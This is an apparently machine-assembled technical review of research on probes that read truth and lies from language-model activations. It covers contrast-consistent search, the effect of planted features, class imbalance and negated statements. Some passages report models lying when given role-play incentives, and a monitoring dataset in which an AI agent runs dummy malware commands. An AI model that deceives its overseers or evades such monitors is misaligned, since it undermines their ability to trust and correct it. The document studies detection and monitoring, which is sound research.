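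The wider disagreement is about how many truth-like features a model contains. Burns had suggested there might be few enough for researchers to list them and identify the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because predicting internet text requires some representation of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Adding more consistency rules would not help much if those beliefs are as consistent as the model's own. The argument is plausible, but the Alice experiments are limited evidence for it. Word matching could explain the results when Alice's opinion is stated, and her unstated opinion misled CCS in only one model.

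### Changing the prompt template

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the prompt without planting a feature. Using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they compared a plain prompt with two that included instructions to take each question literally and avoid popular myths, one of which attributed the instructions to a "Professor Smith". Both raised accuracy on Chinchilla, especially for PCA and k-means, but the differences on the two T5 models were less systematic. They argue that such instructions should not affect a probe that detects knowledge.

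A better prompt might help the model work out more answers, in which case a good probe should improve too. Laurito and colleagues provide a way to check this. They judged many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, so their main experiment used CommonClaim, another collection of true and false statements. The table gives their accuracies for Mistral-7B in per cent.

| Probe | Plain | Literal | Professor |
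|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 81 | 81 | 81 |

If the instructions had helped the model work out more answers, the probe trained with labels should also have improved. Its accuracy stayed constant, which suggests that the information was equally available under all three prompts and that the wording only made it easier to find without labels.

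### Agreement between CCS and PCA

CCS looks for logical consistency and PCA for variance, but Farquhar and colleagues found that their predictions agreed more often than independent errors would produce in every case tested. For example, two classifiers that are each 80% accurate and err independently agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. Farquhar and colleagues take the higher agreement as support for the view that the consistency condition has little effect.

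However, any two reasonable classifiers trained on the same activations will tend to fail on the same hard questions, so they would agree more often than independent classifiers even if consistency mattered. Schouten and Bloem's ablation is more direct evidence, and their results at the closing full stop show that CCS and PCA do not agree at every token position.

### How a word shared by both halves survives

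The result with "Banana" and "Shed" is puzzling because both texts in a contrast pair contain the same word, so its effect should cancel out when a method compares them. Laurito and colleagues explain how the effect can persist through an exclusive-or, a feature that depends on whether two other features match.

Let a be +1 if the label is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative", let b be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let y be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The label is correct when a and y have the same sign, so the product ay represents truth. Now suppose that the model also represents the product ab, the exclusive-or of label and random word. A simplified activation is

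φ = a·u + b·v + y·r + ab·w + ay·m

where u, v, r, w and m are the directions for the label, the random word, the sentiment of the review, the label–word combination and truth. If b and y are balanced, the usual normalisation removes a·u. Subtracting the normalised "negative" activation from the "positive" one cancels b·v and y·r, because they are the same in both texts, and leaves

d = 2b·w + 2y·m

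The random word appears again in the term with w. Along that direction, the two halves of each pair get opposite scores, just as they do along the truth direction. In this simplified model, truth is also an exclusive-or, of label and sentiment, so the loss distinguishes the two directions only by size. CCS and PCA will both favour whichever of w and m is larger.

For the Alice prompts, such a combination would be useful for a model to represent because it records whether the label agrees with her opinion. It is less clear why a model would combine a sentiment label with "Banana". Laurito and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models represent exclusive-ors of unrelated features, but they do not isolate the combined direction in their own experiments.

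### Cluster normalisation

Their remedy first averages the two activations in each pair. In the simplified model, this average is b·v + y·r, which contains the random word but neither truth nor the label. A clustering algorithm then groups the averages, ideally into one cluster for "Banana" and one for "Shed". Within each cluster, the method normalises the "positive" and "negative" activations separately. Because b is constant within a cluster, subtracting the mean of each set removes ab·w and a·u, leaving only 2y·m in the difference.

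Laurito and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B with the modified IMDb prompts, training on 70% of the data. The table gives mean test accuracy (%) on sentiment.

| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77 | 77 |
| PCA | 51 | 68 |
| PCA with cluster normalisation | 81 | 69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 94 | 85 |

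The gains from cluster normalisation are large for random words but uneven for Alice's opinion, where PCA barely improves. With her opinion in the prompt, most ordinary CCS probes scored at chance on sentiment, yet Laurito and colleagues report that the opinion influenced only a few of them. A drop to 50% therefore does not show that a probe has found the planted feature unless its accuracy on that feature is also measured. Cluster normalisation usually helped across the six models tested, but it made results worse on Phi-2.

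The method depends on truth being balanced within each cluster. The average also contains y·r, the sentiment of the review, which is the same in both texts. If the algorithm grouped the reviews by sentiment instead of by random word, the correct label would be constant within each cluster, and the normalisation would remove truth along with the distraction. The improvement on IMDb suggests this mostly did not happen there. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the averages carry no information about truth, and that this assumption needs more study.

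Cluster normalisation also does not reduce sensitivity to the prompt template. On CommonClaim, it changed accuracy by at most one percentage point for all three prompts. It does not distinguish the model's own knowledge from that of a simulated character either.

### Political leaning, toxicity and other salient features

In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including several that do not use probes. They began with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, they gave the model one correct and one incorrect solution and asked whether the first was better. They then attached a distracting feature to a randomly chosen solution.

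| Added feature | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution | Falls by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Stays within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Stays within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion misleads the probes most because it is the most prominent of the three features to the model. They did not measure prominence separately, so this explanation is hard to test against others. Another possible explanation is that in most ordinary text a professor's answer, unlike punctuation, is real evidence about which solution is right.

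Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA on the professor prompts. In the Alice prompts, her opinion was one of two fixed sentences, which should form clear clusters. The professor gives a different number for each problem, and agreement depends on comparing that number with the solutions, so the averaged activations may not separate into two groups.

Two other datasets naturally contain competing features. LIAR consists of political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness, as intended. When the prompt asked about correctness, the answers of every unsupervised method still matched leaning better, except for ensembles of principal components, which combine the scores of many components instead of using only the first. A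 probe trained with labels on number comparisons also followed political leaning, so the problem affects supervised methods too. Task difficulty probably contributes, since an 8-billion-parameter model may recognise a left-wing statement much more easily than it can check a politician's facts.

On Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, the competing features were toxicity and sexual explicitness. Most methods' answers matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. The only exception was bootstrapped few-shot prompting, in which the model labels some examples, sees them with those labels in its next prompt, and repeats the process. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work, notes that ensembles of principal components did not help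 on this dataset.

Farquhar and colleagues predicted that later unsupervised methods would have similar problems, and bootstrapping is a useful test of that prediction. It is similar to internal coherence maximisation (ICM) but takes less compute. ICM searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that ICM reached 77.0% on GSM8K and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 67.0% and 63.0% for CCS at its best layer. Canavan and colleagues found that bootstrapping avoided toxicity on Civil Comments but followed political leaning on LIAR, so higher accuracy on standard benchmarks did not make it reliable at finding the feature the prompt asked for.

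## Training sets with mostly true or mostly false statements

Most of the unsupervised results so far come from training sets with about as many true claims as false ones. Burns and colleagues balanced theirs, and *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), an earlier post by members of Canavan's group, lists approximately balanced training sets among its "idealized conditions". Real data is often imbalanced. Someone searching thousands of an AI agent's actions for a rare malicious one will have almost entirely harmless examples, and balancing them requires the labels that an unsupervised method is supposed to do without. Angsten and Hays (2023) raised this objection in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*.

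Class imbalance means that most of the claims are true or most are false, so most of the questions have the same answer, "yes" or "no". The statements are still balanced, because each contrast pair contains one true and one false statement. Imbalance causes problems in contrast-consistent search (CCS) because of centring, which normalises the "yes" and "no" halves of the pairs separately.

### How centring shrinks the truth signal

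A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model represents truth as one coordinate, +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and a share p of the claims are true. The "yes" half of a pair has +1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false, so the "yes" halves average p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The "no" halves average 1 − 2p. Subtracting these averages gives

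- for a true claim, 2(1 − p) and −2(1 − p), a difference of 4(1 − p)
- for a false claim, −2p and 2p, a difference of −4p

The differences average zero across the dataset, so their variance is

p·16(1 − p)² + (1 − p)·16p² = 16p(1 − p)

| Share of true claims | Difference, true claims | Difference, false claims | Variance due to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −3.2 | 2.56 |
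| 0.9 | 0.4 | −3.6 | 1.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | −3.96 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

The formula is symmetric, so a training set with 1% true claims is as bad as one with 99%.

CCS and principal component analysis (PCA) both favour directions along which the differences have high variance. Suppose the model also represents another balanced feature half as strongly as truth, with a variance of 1. When half the claims are true, truth has a variance of 4, so PCA returns the truth direction. Once more than about 93% of the claims are true, the variance of truth falls below 1 and PCA returns the other feature's direction.

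A probe that finds the right direction can still put its cutoff in the wrong place. CCS answers "yes" when p(x⁺) is larger than p(x⁻), so its cutoff is always at a difference of zero. With 90% true claims, the true ones are centered at only 0.4. If the differences vary randomly around each group's center with a standard deviation of 1, about a third of the true claims fall below zero. Accuracy on claims with the same mix is then 69%, compared with 90% for calling everything true. With balanced claims and the same noise, accuracy would be 98%. The AUROC is above 0.99 in both cases because the two groups are still 4 apart.

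Angsten and Hays tested CCS on datasets from the original paper after removing some examples with one of the two answers. On IMDB film reviews, both accuracy and AUROC fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, a textual-inference dataset, they fell considerably only at 10/90. A misplaced cutoff cannot lower the AUROC, so the direction itself probably got worse too. Angsten and Hays were still surprised by how well CCS tolerated imbalance on some datasets. By the formula, 64% of the variance due to truth remains at 20/80 and 36% at 10/90, so moderate imbalance should do little harm where truth is by far the most prominent feature.

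### Training only on correct or only on incorrect solutions

Canavan and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems, varying the share of correct solutions from 0% to 100%. They then tested how well each probe ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. The formula predicts equally poor results at 0% and 100%.

As predicted, the CCS and PCA probes did significantly worse when trained on only correct solutions than on a balanced set. But when trained on only incorrect solutions, they did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain the asymmetry.

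The result is even more puzzling because there is a stronger argument than the one about variance, which Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues mention in a post on the work. If every training claim is incorrect, every "yes" half is false and every "no" half is true. Telling true from false is then the same task as telling "no" from "yes", and centring has given those two groups the same mean. A linear classifier therefore gives both groups the same average score. Under a convex loss, such as the one logistic regression uses, spreading the scores around that average can only increase the expected loss, so even a classifier trained with labels can do no better than a constant output.

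This argument does not apply to CCS, because its loss is not convex. Like PCA, CCS also favours high-variance directions. The probes could therefore have found the truth direction if incorrect solutions varied along it.

That is plausible, since the illustration above places every false statement at exactly −1. If the strength of the truth signal instead varies between claims with standard deviation τ, a training set from a single class has a variance of 4τ² along the truth direction, not zero. Incorrect solutions can vary more than correct ones, from a single arithmetic slip to complete nonsense. If τ were 0.5 for incorrect solutions and 0.1 for correct ones, the remaining variance would be 1 for incorrect solutions and 0.04 for correct ones. That difference would produce the asymmetry, but this explanation is speculative. An easy way to check it would be to measure the spread of each group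 along the direction of a probe trained on balanced, labelled data.

### Rare malicious commands

The second dataset, Ctrl-Z, is closer to what a monitor would face. It contains sequences of ten shell commands that an AI agent, usually GPT-4o mini, ran while carrying out a task. In the malicious sequences, the agent also downloaded and executed a dummy malware file. Canavan and colleagues made the training set 50%, 99% or 100% safe and measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

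When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that used the training set exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. Only a probe trained on labeled examples of simple number comparisons did. It isn't trained on the command data, so the imbalance in that data can't affect it. This probe reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model, where CCS with a balanced training set reached 0.75.

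Canavan and colleagues report that performance on this dataset was already low with balanced training data, so imbalance is only part of the problem. They attribute the low performance to prominent features unrelated to safety, such as length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so length acts here like the planted features in the previous section.

The dataset also has a confound that could raise a probe's score. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, a side effect of how Canavan and colleagues selected the runs. A classifier that only recognised the weaker model's commands would rank those 58% correctly and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79. Those commands may be hard to recognise from the text, and there is no evidence that any probe did so. Still, 0.79 is higher than CCS's 0.75, so even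 the better scores on this dataset are weak evidence that a probe detects malice.

Canavan and colleagues suggest labeling the training set roughly with a weak classifier, such as zero-shot prompting, and resampling it to be more balanced. They warn that prominent features could mislead the weak classifier too. Resampling also works well only if the classifier is already good at the task. For example, if 100 of 10,000 sequences are malicious, a classifier that flags 80% of the malicious sequences and 20% of the safe ones will flag 80 malicious and 1,980 safe sequences. Drawing half the new training set from the flagged sequences and half from the rest raises the malicious share from 1% to only about 2%, and the variance due to truth from 4% to 8% of its value in a balanced set.

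### What imbalance does to supervised probes

Labels make a probe much less vulnerable, provided the training set contains enough examples of the rarer class. The difference of means, for instance, has the same expected direction whatever the proportions, although with ten false statements the average of the false class will be noisy. What does change is the probability that a probe outputs. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a statement with activation x is true are

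log[p/(1 − p)] + log[P(x | true)/P(x | false)]

Here p is the base rate, the share of true statements. Logistic regression fits the sum of the two terms without estimating each one separately. Google's *Datasets*, a teaching page on machine learning, likewise explains that standard training conflates what each class looks like with how common it is. In the simplest case, where both classes have the same spread, the base rate changes only the constant b, not the direction. The probe then ranks statements just as well on data with a different base rate, but its probabilities are off by a fixed amount in log-odds, and its cutoff is in the wrong place.

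How much this matters depends on the metric. Suppose a detector of false answers flags 80% of them and 15% of true answers, whatever the base rate. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are false, recall is the share of false answers that the detector flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| | 35% false | 10% false |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the detector | 83% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy of never flagging anything | 65% | 90% |
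| Precision | 74% | 37% |
| F1 of the detector | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| F1 of flagging everything | 0.52 | 0.18 |

The detector is equally good in both columns. Its accuracy is slightly higher at the lower base rate, but below that of a rule that never flags anything. Its F1 drops by a third because there are far more false alarms for each correct flag. AUROC would be the same in both columns, so it would not reflect the extra false alarms.

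### Grounding probes at different hallucination rates

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) provides a real example. Its probes detect hallucinations in answers that a model writes from retrieved documents, where a hallucination is any content the documents do not support. An unsupported sentence can be true, so hallucination is not quite the same as falsehood, but the statistics work the same way. A separate language model reads the documents, the question and the answer, and a logistic regression classifies its activations. Rathmayr and colleagues trained the regression on 15,090 annotated answers and tested it on 2,700 others, 450 from each of six models.

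| Test answers | Share with hallucinations | AUROC | F1 at a cutoff of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six models | 34.9% | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.3% and 10.2% | 0.811 and 0.824 | 0.404–0.405 |

The problem with the default cutoff of 0.5 shows up only in the separate results for the two GPT models. On the combined test set, its F1 was within 0.006 of the best that any cutoff could achieve. Part of the fall in F1 to 0.40 is due to the base rate, because flagging every answer would score 0.52 on the combined set but only 0.17 to 0.19 on these two models. The probe also ranks their answers somewhat less well. These figures are rough because the test set contains only 42 hallucinated answers from GPT-4.

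The rest of the fall probably comes from calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Rathmayr and colleagues weighted the two classes equally during training, as if half the answers contained hallucinations. Ideally, an output of 0.5 from such a probe means that the activation is equally typical of both classes. If only 10% of answers contain hallucinations, an output of 0.5 then corresponds to a 10% chance of hallucination, and an output of 0.9 to an even chance. The probes' average calibration error ranged from 0.073 to 0.088 on the combined test set, depending on which model read the answers, and reached 0.121 on individual tasks.

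A cutoff can be much worse than this without affecting AUROC. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model directly whether an answer contained unsupported content, its AUROC was 0.661 and its F1 was 0.239. MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents, had almost the same AUROC, 0.663, but an F1 of 0.577. The Qwen model apparently almost never answered "yes", which lowered its F1 without affecting how it ranked the answers.

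Base rates can also affect AUROC when a test set mixes groups. The share of hallucinated answers ranged from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, so a probe could raise its AUROC by recognising which model wrote an answer. Based on the six published rates, a classifier that used only the model's identity would reach an AUROC of about 0.72 on the combined test set. Identifying the model doesn't help within a single model's answers, where the probe averaged 0.857, compared with 0.894 on the combined set. Most of the probe's performance therefore doesn't depend on identifying the model, but the baseline for the combined figure is about 0.72 rather than 0.5.

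Rathmayr and colleagues advise anyone whose data has a different base rate to set their own cutoff. That requires labelled examples from the new setting. If 10% of answers are hallucinations, someone has to check about 500 answers to find 50.

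## Probes trained on affirmative statements and tested on negated ones

A training set in which nearly all the statements are affirmative can mislead a probe, even if the labels are reliable and there are equal numbers of true and false statements. For example, "Beijing is in China" is true and "Beijing is in Canada" is false, but adding "not" to each swaps their labels while hardly changing the words. Several groups found that probes trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones poorly or even backwards. The groups disagree about whether the cause is the probe, its training data or the language model.

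### The true/false dataset and the leave-one-topic-out test

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained an early supervised truth probe. They expected models to represent truth because it helps predict what comes next. A correction is more likely to follow a false sentence, such as "The sun orbits the Earth", than a true one.

They compiled 6,084 statements on six topics. For five topics, they took facts from a table and made false statements by substituting a value from another row, changing "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" to "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the sixth, scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, then removed 48 that at least one of two annotators questioned.

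Their classifier, SAPLMA, is an MLP with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The table gives its accuracy (%) at the best of the five layers they tried in each model.

| Held-out topic | Statements | OPT-6.7B, layer 20 | Llama-2-7B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 81 | 92 |
| Inventions | 876 | 73 | 89 |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 62 | 69 |
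| Animals | 1,008 | 61 | 78 |
| Companies | 1,200 | 81 | 87 |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 68 | 83 |
| Average | | 71 | 83 |

Azaria and Mitchell also shuffled the training labels. On OPT-6.7B, SAPLMA fit only 62.5% of the shuffled labels, compared with 86.4% of the real ones. The real labels therefore follow some pattern in the activations, but the test does not show that the pattern is truth.

Holding out a topic changes the subject of the sentences but not their form. Nearly all the statements are affirmative, and the true ones tend to link two things that often appear together in text. In a separate list of examples, Azaria and Mitchell tested two negated sentences. SAPLMA gave "Humans don't need water" a 0.03 probability of being true and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" 0.08. Both sentences are false, so a probe that labeled every negated sentence false would have done just as well.

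### Accuracy below chance on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probe on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 60 layers. They added 10,000 statements about capital cities to the training data and wrote negated versions of statements about scientific facts and companies. For each dataset and layer, they kept the most accurate of ten probes, so the accuracies below (%) are, if anything, too high.

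| Test statements | Negated statements in training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, affirmative | None | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Facts, negated | None | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Facts, negated | Companies | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies, affirmative | None | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Companies, negated | None | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Companies, negated | Facts | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

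About half the negated statements are true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probes trained without negated statements did clearly worse than that on the facts dataset. The evidence from the companies dataset is weaker, because with 550 negated statements the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the 46.0% accuracy could be due to chance.

A probe unaffected by "not" would get negated facts wrong about as often as it gets affirmative ones right, so its accuracy on negated facts would be about 18%. The actual accuracy of 37% to 41% is between that figure and chance.

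For the second test, Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements about the other subject to the training data, along with the affirmative versions of the test statements. Accuracy was 53% to 63%, which they found surprisingly poor. However, for the test on negated facts, they added only 550 negated statements to roughly 16,000 affirmative ones, or about 3%. The training data also included each test statement without "not" and with the opposite label, which could push a flexible classifier towards the wrong answer. The result is therefore weak evidence against training on both affirmative and negated statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann expected that more negated examples would probably produce better probes.

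Using late layers may also have contributed to the probes' failure on negated statements. In Azaria and Mitchell's test on Llama-2-7B, accuracy dropped from 83% at the middle layer to 71% at the last. Readers commenting on *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter online version of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, recommended earlier layers. But the choice of layer cannot be the whole explanation, because Marks and Tegmark used a layer nearer the middle and also found that probes trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones.

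### CCS on statements and their negations

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), using each statement and its negation as a contrast pair. The probes achieved a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate, and choosing the better of the two signs guarantees at least 50%.

An MLP probe at layer 56 gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01. It had evidently learned to detect negation. At layer 52, the averages were 0.39 and 0.60, so the probe there must have used some other feature, but it was no more accurate.

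The usual normalisation of the two halves is supposed to prevent this. It stops a linear probe from separating them completely, but an MLP can still use other differences, such as how the activations spread around the average. This fits the online version of the paper, which reports the problem only for MLP probes.

Linear probes did no better, with accuracies of 53% to 56%. They had far more weights than there were pairs to fit, so almost any division of the pairs could probably give a low loss too.

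### Properties that match truth in the training data

Levinstein and Herrmann see negation as one example of a more general problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is undisputed, which excludes claims such as "France is hexagonal". Among the remaining statements, truth nearly coincides with properties such as "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "true and contains no negation". A probe that detected any of these would score well. Better datasets can rule out some of these alternatives, but ruling out all of them would require statements that nobody can label reliably.

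CCS needs no labels but has a similar problem, because properties such as "true and commonly believed" can also satisfy its consistency condition. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that adding further rules of probability would rule out some of these properties but fall far short of isolating truth.

The argument shows that many properties are compatible with a high score, but not which one a given probe detects. The property "true and contains no negation" cannot explain the paper's own results on facts. A probe for that property would classify every negated statement as false and score 50%. A probe that scores 37% must respond to something whose relation to truth reverses when "not" is added.

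### A general direction and one that reverses with polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, identified such a feature. They used six topics from earlier datasets, each in an affirmative and a negated version, and recorded activations at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct over the final token. They modelled each activation as

φ ≈ μ + t·g + t·n·r

where μ is the average for the topic and polarity, t is +1 for true and −1 for false statements, and n is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both polarities. The vector r does so for affirmative statements but points from true to false for negated ones.

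The product t·n is the truth value of the claim without "not". "Beijing is not in China" is false (t = −1) and negated (n = −1), so t·n is +1, the same as for "Beijing is in China". The reversing direction might therefore represent the truth of the embedded claim, or merely the close association between Beijing and China that Marks and Tegmark had suggested as a confound. Bürger and colleagues do not try to distinguish these possibilities.

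They estimated g and r by least squares on five topics and tested them on the sixth. The AUROC along g was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The AUROC along r was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

An example shows how this produces scores below chance. Suppose g has length 1, r has length 1.2, and they are at right angles. In affirmative statements the two parts always occur together, so a difference-of-means probe learns the direction g + r. Leaving out μ, its scores are

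- for affirmative statements, t(g + r)·(g + r) = t(1 + 1.44) = 2.44t
- for negated statements, t(g − r)·(g + r) = t(1 − 1.44) = −0.44t

True negated statements score −0.44 and false ones +0.44, so the probe ranks the false ones higher. If the activations also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the probe is 94% accurate on affirmative statements and 39% accurate on negated ones. The 39% figure happens to be close to Levinstein and Herrmann's results on facts.

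The next table repeats the calculation with other lengths of r, keeping g at 1.

| Length of r | AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

A longer r makes the probe better on affirmative statements and worse on negated ones. High accuracy on affirmative statements can therefore come partly from the same feature that makes the probe fail on negated ones. A speaker's role could have the same effect as polarity if it changed how truth relates to the expected answer.

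Bürger and colleagues found a similar two-dimensional structure in five other models, including LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-2-27B. These two dimensions do not account for every difference between true and false statements. True and false number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", differed along g but not along r. After the researchers removed both directions from the activations, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Each topic apparently has its own features that correlate with truth, so a probe trained on a single topic may learn those as well.

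### Training on both polarities

If a share q of the training statements is negated, and truth is balanced within each polarity, the difference of means points along

g + (1 − 2q)r

With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, r cancels out and only g remains. With 3% negated statements, as in Levinstein and Herrmann's second test on facts, r keeps about 93% of its weight. At that proportion, the score of true negated statements in the example above would rise only from −0.44 to about −0.34. It would become positive only with more than 15% negated statements. An MLP can adjust more flexibly than a difference of means, which may be why accuracy in Levinstein and Herrmann's test rose as much as it did.

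Bürger and colleagues' results agree with this calculation. A direction learned from affirmative statements about cities transferred to affirmative scientific facts but not to negated statements. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data corrected this. It also improved the separation of true from false statements joined by "and" or "or", although the training data contained no such statements.

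They also introduced a probe called TTPD (training of truth and polarity direction). It projects each activation onto g and onto a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, then fits a logistic regression to the two projections. The second direction lets the cutoff differ between polarities. They trained TTPD and older methods on both polarities and compared them on held-out topics.

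| Probe | Accuracy on held-out topics (%) |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7 |
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2 |
| Difference of means | 92.2 ± 0.4 |
| CCS | 84.8 ± 6.4 |

Ordinary logistic regression does as well as TTPD, so the improvement on negated statements comes from the training data and does not require a new kind of probe. CCS also did far better than in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments, although it again used statements and their negations as contrast pairs. The model, layer and amount of data all differed, so it is unclear from this comparison which of them mattered.

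TTPD had a clearer advantage on replies that the model wrote while playing roles such as a salesperson, some of which gave it an incentive to lie. It classified 94% of 104 unambiguous replies correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression. But the model usually lied when it had an incentive and told the truth when it did not. Only six honest replies came from prompts with an incentive to lie, too few to show that the probe detects lies rather than the incentive to lie. In 2026, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, which Bürger co-wrote, found that many earlier probes failed when models adopted personas with false beliefs.

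### Differences between models

Bao and colleagues dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion that the probes are at fault. They argue that weaker models do not represent truth consistently across negation, so no probe could find a consistent direction in them. To test this, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5.

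| Model | Successful topics out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

Mistral-7B, from a different developer, also succeeded on four topics. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the four kinds of probe performed almost equally well, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of probe. This is good evidence that the difficulty is not specific to MLPs. Size alone does not explain the pattern, because Llama-3.1-8B did much better than Llama-2-7B. It also does not explain the failure on LLaMA 30b, which is larger than Llama-2-13B.

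However, the criterion for success is very lenient. A probe whose scores were unrelated to truth would have an AUROC above 0.5 on about half the topics. If the topics were independent, it would have a 34% chance of succeeding on at least four of the six and an 11% chance of succeeding on at least five. Only the results at the two ends of the table, zero and six, are unlikely to arise by chance (about 1.6% each). The counts are therefore evidence of a difference between the weakest and the strongest model, but little evidence about the models in between. They also leave out the size of the AUROC, which is better evidence. A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 counts as a success, although it ranks 45% of true–false pairs the wrong way round.

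An AUROC reliably above 0.5 would not show that a model has a single truth direction. In Bürger and colleagues' account, a difference-of-means probe has an AUROC above 0.5 whenever g, the general part, is longer than r, the reversing part. In the example, an r of 0.8 gives an AUROC of 0.65. This is a success by Bao and colleagues' criterion, although r is still nearly as long as g. The two accounts are therefore compatible, because a more capable model might have both directions, with r shorter relative to g.

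This would make sense if representing the truth of a negated statement takes an extra step, with the model first evaluating the claim without "not" and then reversing the result. A weaker model might complete only the first step by the probed layer, leaving a strong r and a weak g. But the results from the two Llama-2-7B models are not enough to tell whether this happens, because a probe can fail to transfer even when the information is present. To show that the information was missing, Bao and colleagues would have had to train probes on both polarities and find that these also failed.

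Bao and colleagues left TTPD out of their main experiments, partly because they expected it to have no advantage on capable models. They also found that its outputs resembled those of the difference-of-means probe on yes/no questions about short passages. This resemblance is not evidence against two directions, because they had trained both probes on affirmative and negated statements together, and with such data the difference of means already points close to g.

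A more direct test would be to estimate g and r separately in each of the eight Llama models. If capability makes the representation of truth more consistent, r should be smaller relative to g in the more capable models, and probes trained only on affirmative statements should come closer to the accuracy of those trained on both polarities.

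## Text likelihood and wording in curated true/false datasets

Text likelihood can also coincide with truth in a training set. People write that Paris is in France far more often than that it is in Japan, so language models, which learn to predict text, tend to assign higher probability to true statements than to false ones. Marks and Tegmark built their datasets partly to test whether probes detect likelihood instead of truth. Their short, uniform sentences rule out many confounds but cannot show whether a model still separates true statements from false ones when the wording changes.

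### Statements built from templates

The main datasets contain simple, uncontroversial statements that a model probably understands.

| Dataset | Template | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of [city] is in [country] | 1,496 |
| Translations | The Spanish word [word] means [word] | 354 |
| Number comparisons | [x] is larger than [y]; [x] is smaller than [y] | 1,980 each |
| Negations | The first two templates with "not" | 1,496 and 354 |
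| Conjunctions and disjunctions | It is the case both that … and that …; either that … or that … | 1,500 each |

The sentences in each dataset have the same structure, so a probe cannot use structure to tell true from false. Each city appears in one true and one false statement, so a probe cannot use the city's name alone either. To keep the country's name from predicting whether a statement is true, Marks and Tegmark drew false countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements. If a quarter of the cities were Chinese and the false countries were drawn evenly from a list of 100, about 97% of the statements ending in "China" would be true. Proportional sampling would reduce this to about 57%. A small cue remains because China can never be the false country for a Chinese city.

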